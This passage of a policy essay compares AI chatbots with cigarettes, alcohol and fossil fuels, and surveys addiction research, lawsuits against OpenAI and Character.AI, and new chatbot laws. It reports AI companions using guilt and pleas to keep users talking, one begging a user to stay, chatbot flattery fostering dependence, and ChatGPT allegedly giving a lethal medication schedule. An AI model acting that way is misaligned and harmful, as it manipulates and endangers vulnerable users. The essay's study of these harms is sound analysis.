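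Her point about benefits applies even more strongly to chatbots, which can teach maths and write software. Her point about physical harm applies less well, because people act on a chatbot's advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by parents who say ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the medication that was keeping her alive. Free speech protections limit what a government may do about a product, but they don't affect whether the product is harmful.

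Another defence of social media fails for chatbots. According to *AI’s ‘Big Tobacco’ Moment Is Coming* (2026), Meta's head of communications shared a post saying that people are drawn to social media mostly by the humans who post there. An AI company can't say this about its chatbot, because its own model writes every reply.

ASH, a British charity that campaigns against tobacco, also has doubts about the comparison. Its *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026) notes that smoking kills nearly two-thirds of long-term users. ASH thinks tobacco is more useful as a lesson in how governments should treat powerful industries than as a measure of how harmful other products are.

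### Seven features compared

| Feature | AI chatbots | Cigarettes | Alcohol | Leveraged trading | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Large in total, small for the typical user | Pleasure and relief from craving | Sociability, for most drinkers | Suspense, or insurance for a few | Very large, for nearly everyone |
| Who is harmed | Users, and sometimes others | Mostly smokers | Drinkers and people around them | Mostly traders | Mostly other people |
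| Delay before harm shows | Minutes (bad advice) to years (lost skills) | Decades | Hours to decades | Often the same day | Days (smoke) to centuries (warming) |
| Dependence | Suspected in a minority | Common | A minority of drinkers | A minority, as with gambling | Reliance, but not addiction |
| Concentration | A minority gets most of the measured benefit | Most smokers smoke daily | A tenth of adults may drink three-quarters | About 23% of Indian traders bear nearly 90% of the losses | Widespread, though richer people use more |
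| Can the seller remove the harm and keep the product? | Often, if it comes from the model's behaviour | No, and "light" cigarettes failed | Only by removing the alcohol | Partly, with lower leverage and fees | Lead yes, carbon dioxide no |
| Can users switch? | Easily for most tasks, less easily from a companion | To other nicotine products | Easily, unless dependent | Easily, to ordinary funds | Slowly, and often at a cost |

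An AI companion used every night for comfort looks most like alcohol, because most users seem to suffer no serious harm but a minority may become dependent. AI as a whole is closer to fossil fuels, since its total benefits are large and some of its harm falls on people who don't use it. Flattery by AI products resembles lead in petrol, which refiners could remove without taking away what drivers wanted. Cigarettes are probably the worst match, because they offer little besides nicotine and nobody has found a way to make them safe.

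Chatbots resemble alcohol less in how they make money. A brewer earns more from every extra drink, but a chatbot company that charges a flat $20 a month earns nothing from an extra message and has to pay for the computing. A lonely subscriber who talks all night may therefore be one of its least profitable customers. However, heavy users may be the least likely to cancel, and advertising could make their extra messages profitable.

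### Can people be addicted to a chatbot?

Psychiatrists have no diagnosis of chatbot addiction, but that doesn't rule it out, since the American diagnostic manual classed gambling as an addiction only in 2013. Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026), by a researcher who studies the question, says that heavy chatbot use is linked to brain activity and behaviour associated with addiction, but that the science isn't settled.

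Researchers often measure such addictions by adapting questionnaires about drugs or gambling. They ask people whether they feel bad without the product, neglect other things for it, or have tried and failed to cut down. Questions like these can make ordinary attachment look like an illness. In 2021, Liam Satchell and colleagues reworded questionnaires about social media addiction to ask about spending time with friends. The usual scoring classified 69% of their participants as addicted to their friends.

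Experiments on what keeps people talking are more informative. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that when users said goodbye, more than a third of companion apps' replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user was about to miss something. *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), by the law professor Gaia Bernstein, quotes a companion that begged its user to stay because it existed solely for them. In De Freitas's experiments, replies like these kept people talking longer, mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. This shows that a company can increase use without making its product more enjoyable, though a few extra messages aren't an addiction. In Kirk's month-long trial, nearly a quarter of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which is closer to what psychologists mean by addiction.

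In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated in 2011 that about 68% of American nicotine users and 23% of drinkers become dependent at some point in their lives. OpenAI looked for signs in a single week's conversations, so its figure could be far too low. Even if the true share were 50 times as high, it would be 7.5%, well below the figure for drinkers.

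Failed attempts to quit, which are common among smokers, would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could recruit people who want to use an AI companion less, then check their account records to see how many succeed.

### A product that can change overnight

OpenAI can change ChatGPT for more than a billion people within days, whereas a cigarette company can't change the cigarettes it has already sold. In OpenAI's own tests, an October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory answers in conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance by 65–80%.

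The same speed makes mistakes more dangerous. If an update caused a crisis for one user in 100,000, it would harm 12,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, possibly before anyone noticed. Evidence also goes out of date quickly, because the company may replace a model before researchers finish a year-long trial of it.

Updates can fix only harms that come from the model's behaviour. Students who have a chatbot write their essays will learn little, however honest and polite the chatbot is. If users liked a harmful quality that an update removed, the company may put some of it back, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5 warmer. Once people have downloaded an open model such as Llama, its maker can't force them to update it.

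The misleading tests of light cigarettes are a good reason not to rely on a company's own tests. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long conversations, so a test that uses only short exchanges could be just as misleading.

### One product with many uses

Cigarettes have one use, but the same chatbot may help a teacher plan a lesson and console a widower. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concludes that separating AI companions from other chatbots isn't meaningful for policy. A law that covered only products sold as companions would miss ChatGPT, which some people use as a companion, but extending it to every chatbot would restrict a lot of harmless homework help.

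Companies can exploit this difficulty. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products.

Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by regulating what a chatbot does instead of what a company calls it. Alcohol also has both harmless and dangerous uses, and the law allows adults to drink but forbids them to drive drunk. A law could similarly forbid romantic conversations between chatbots and children, whether a company sells the chatbot as a friend or as a tutor. Enforcing such a rule, however, would require companies to monitor private conversations and find out which users are children.

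### Lawsuits over deaths and dependence

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. A week later, the company promised parental controls, which it released in September. It has since begun estimating users' ages so it can give teenagers a more restricted version of ChatGPT. The timing suggests the lawsuit sped up the controls, although OpenAI may already have been planning them.

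A California court grouped 12 lawsuits against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. A company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, but people who sue over a service usually have to prove the company was negligent.

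George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) shows that Character.AI made the same argument when a mother sued it over her son's death, and also claimed that its chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to go ahead. The company later settled, so no appeal court ruled on either argument. Stan reports that courts have also rejected AI companies' attempts to defend chatbots under Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

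One of the 33 lawsuits concerns a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told reporters that the family hadn't worried about ChatGPT and that his son wouldn't have touched it if he had known there was a risk. No one can know what a warning would have done, but the father's account shows that some families have never heard of the danger.

In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, after Florida had done so. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states also say that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent. When a harm is diffuse, deception may be easier to claim than injury, because a state can try to show that the company misled customers without proving that ChatGPT made a particular person ill.

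### The social media verdicts

Juries have already found social media companies liable in similar cases. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child, and awarded her $6 million. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the judge upheld the verdict. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The same month, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case about protecting children from online predators, according to Claims Journal (2026).

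In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 47 states and several territories, without admitting wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) says the agreement would generally limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. The litigation continues, and CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* describes another addiction case that reached court in October.

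The money alone is unlikely to change much. Meta will pay the $17 billion settlement over ten years, or at most about $1.7 billion a year. Its 2025 revenue was $201 billion, more than a hundred times as much (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The tobacco settlement reduced smoking mostly by raising the price of cigarettes, but Instagram is free, so a similar settlement won't drive users away by raising its price.

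The limits on use could matter more. About $5 billion of the payment depends on competitors accepting similar terms, and Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. If so, some might move to a chatbot.

The cases have also put pressure on AI companies. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, Meta announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jennifer King of Stanford says AI developers can no longer expect five to seven years to work out how to treat young users.

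### New laws and federal inquiries

California and New York require operators of companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. A 2026 Washington State law bans manipulative features that keep users engaged. In June, New York's legislature passed a bill to ban companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's House passed chatbot safeguards for children in September, over a senior Republican's objection that they were invasive.

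Congress has moved more slowly. The House passed a package of online safety measures for children in June, but the Senate had different versions of some of them, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Senators have also proposed bills specifically about chatbots. One of them, the SAFE KIDS Act, is partly a response to fears that chatbots foster emotional dependence in children, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026).

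In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information but didn't accuse them of anything. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had since subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law.

A revised EU directive treats software as a product for liability purposes and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. In *AI Product Liability* (2026), K&L Gates expects the directive and new state laws to make product liability central to the next wave of AI lawsuits.

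OpenAI introduced parental controls and Character.AI banned open-ended chats for minors before most of these laws took effect. Lawsuits therefore probably influenced these decisions more than the laws did, though the companies may also have hoped to prevent stricter legislation.

### The public-health proposal

Bernstein wants the government to treat AI companions more like drugs. Companies would have to show before launch that a companion has adequate guardrails, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. Regulators could recall companions already on the market until their makers fixed them. She argues that bans for minors amount to recalls, because a company could return once it had made its product safe. No government has adopted the whole scheme.

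Her best argument is that a company that makes its companion less addictive may lose users to one that doesn't, and a rule that binds every company would remove that disadvantage. Recalls also suit software, since the maker can often fix it without users having to return it.

Approval before launch would be much harder. Brookings says approval takes about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device, longer than ChatGPT has existed. Regulators would have to decide which updates need a new trial, and nobody has agreed on a test for whether a chatbot displaces friendships.

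Bernstein's evidence that AI companions are worsening a loneliness epidemic is also weak. She notes that Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about 150 minutes a day with friends in person in 2003 and only 35 in 2024. But according to the US Surgeon General, the figure had already fallen to about 40 minutes by 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out.

### Matching the remedy to the harm

Warnings are useful for harms that people can avoid once they know about them. Someone who learns that a chatbot can mistake an emergency for a minor illness can call a doctor instead. Some laws require regular reminders that a chatbot isn't human, but these are likely to help less because most users already know that.

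Age limits are better suited to dependence among children, who are more impulsive than adults and whose parents may never see their conversations. But companies can't enforce these limits without checking adults' ages too, and some children will get round them.

A tax on a product works best when harm rises steadily with use, as it does with petrol. The harm from chatbot messages varies too much for a tax on each message to work well. At one cent per message, a programmer who sends 500 messages a day would pay $5 a day, while someone who receives one piece of dangerous medical advice would pay a cent for it. For AI's effect on the climate, a tax on pollution from power stations would make more sense because it would apply directly to the harm.

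Safety standards suit harms that the seller can remove, such as flattery and dangerous advice. The standards would need to include tests of long conversations, and regulators would have to repeat the tests when the model changed.

Liability is suited to severe harms with a traceable cause, such as a medication schedule preserved in a chat log. It would do little about a diffuse harm, such as a slight loss of writing skill among 100 million people, because few of them would find it worth suing over. Regulators could instead require companies to test some updates on a random group of users first and publish the effects.

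### The case against regulating early

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns lawmakers against moral panic. She thinks age verification and blanket bans would be ineffective, as she says they have been for social media, and would cut children off from useful tools. She also fears that the many state bills could produce inconsistent rules that are hard to comply with. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

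The strongest reason for caution is that some people have no good alternative. The Bennett School (2025) cites figures showing that 16,522 people had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment from Britain's National Health Service. In a study Bernstein cites of students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that Replika saved lives, but a ban could do serious harm if those students were right.

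Early laws can also protect sellers, as the 1965 law on cigarette warnings did by delaying federal limits on advertising. A weak chatbot law, written with the companies' help, could likewise make a better one harder to pass.

Waiting also does harm, as it did during fifty years of leaded petrol, and better evidence may not arrive by itself when companies keep replacing the product. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of a mistake by starting with rules that would do little damage if they proved unnecessary, such as a duty to publish safety tests. Banning every chatbot for minors would be much riskier, because it would take away good tutoring chatbots as well as bad companion chatbots.

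The patchwork of state laws that worries Ambrose would at least help researchers. If one state banned AI companions for minors and its neighbour didn't, they could compare changes in teenagers' loneliness and hospital admissions in the two states. Some teenagers would get round the ban, making its effect harder to detect, but a single national rule would leave no neighbouring state to compare.
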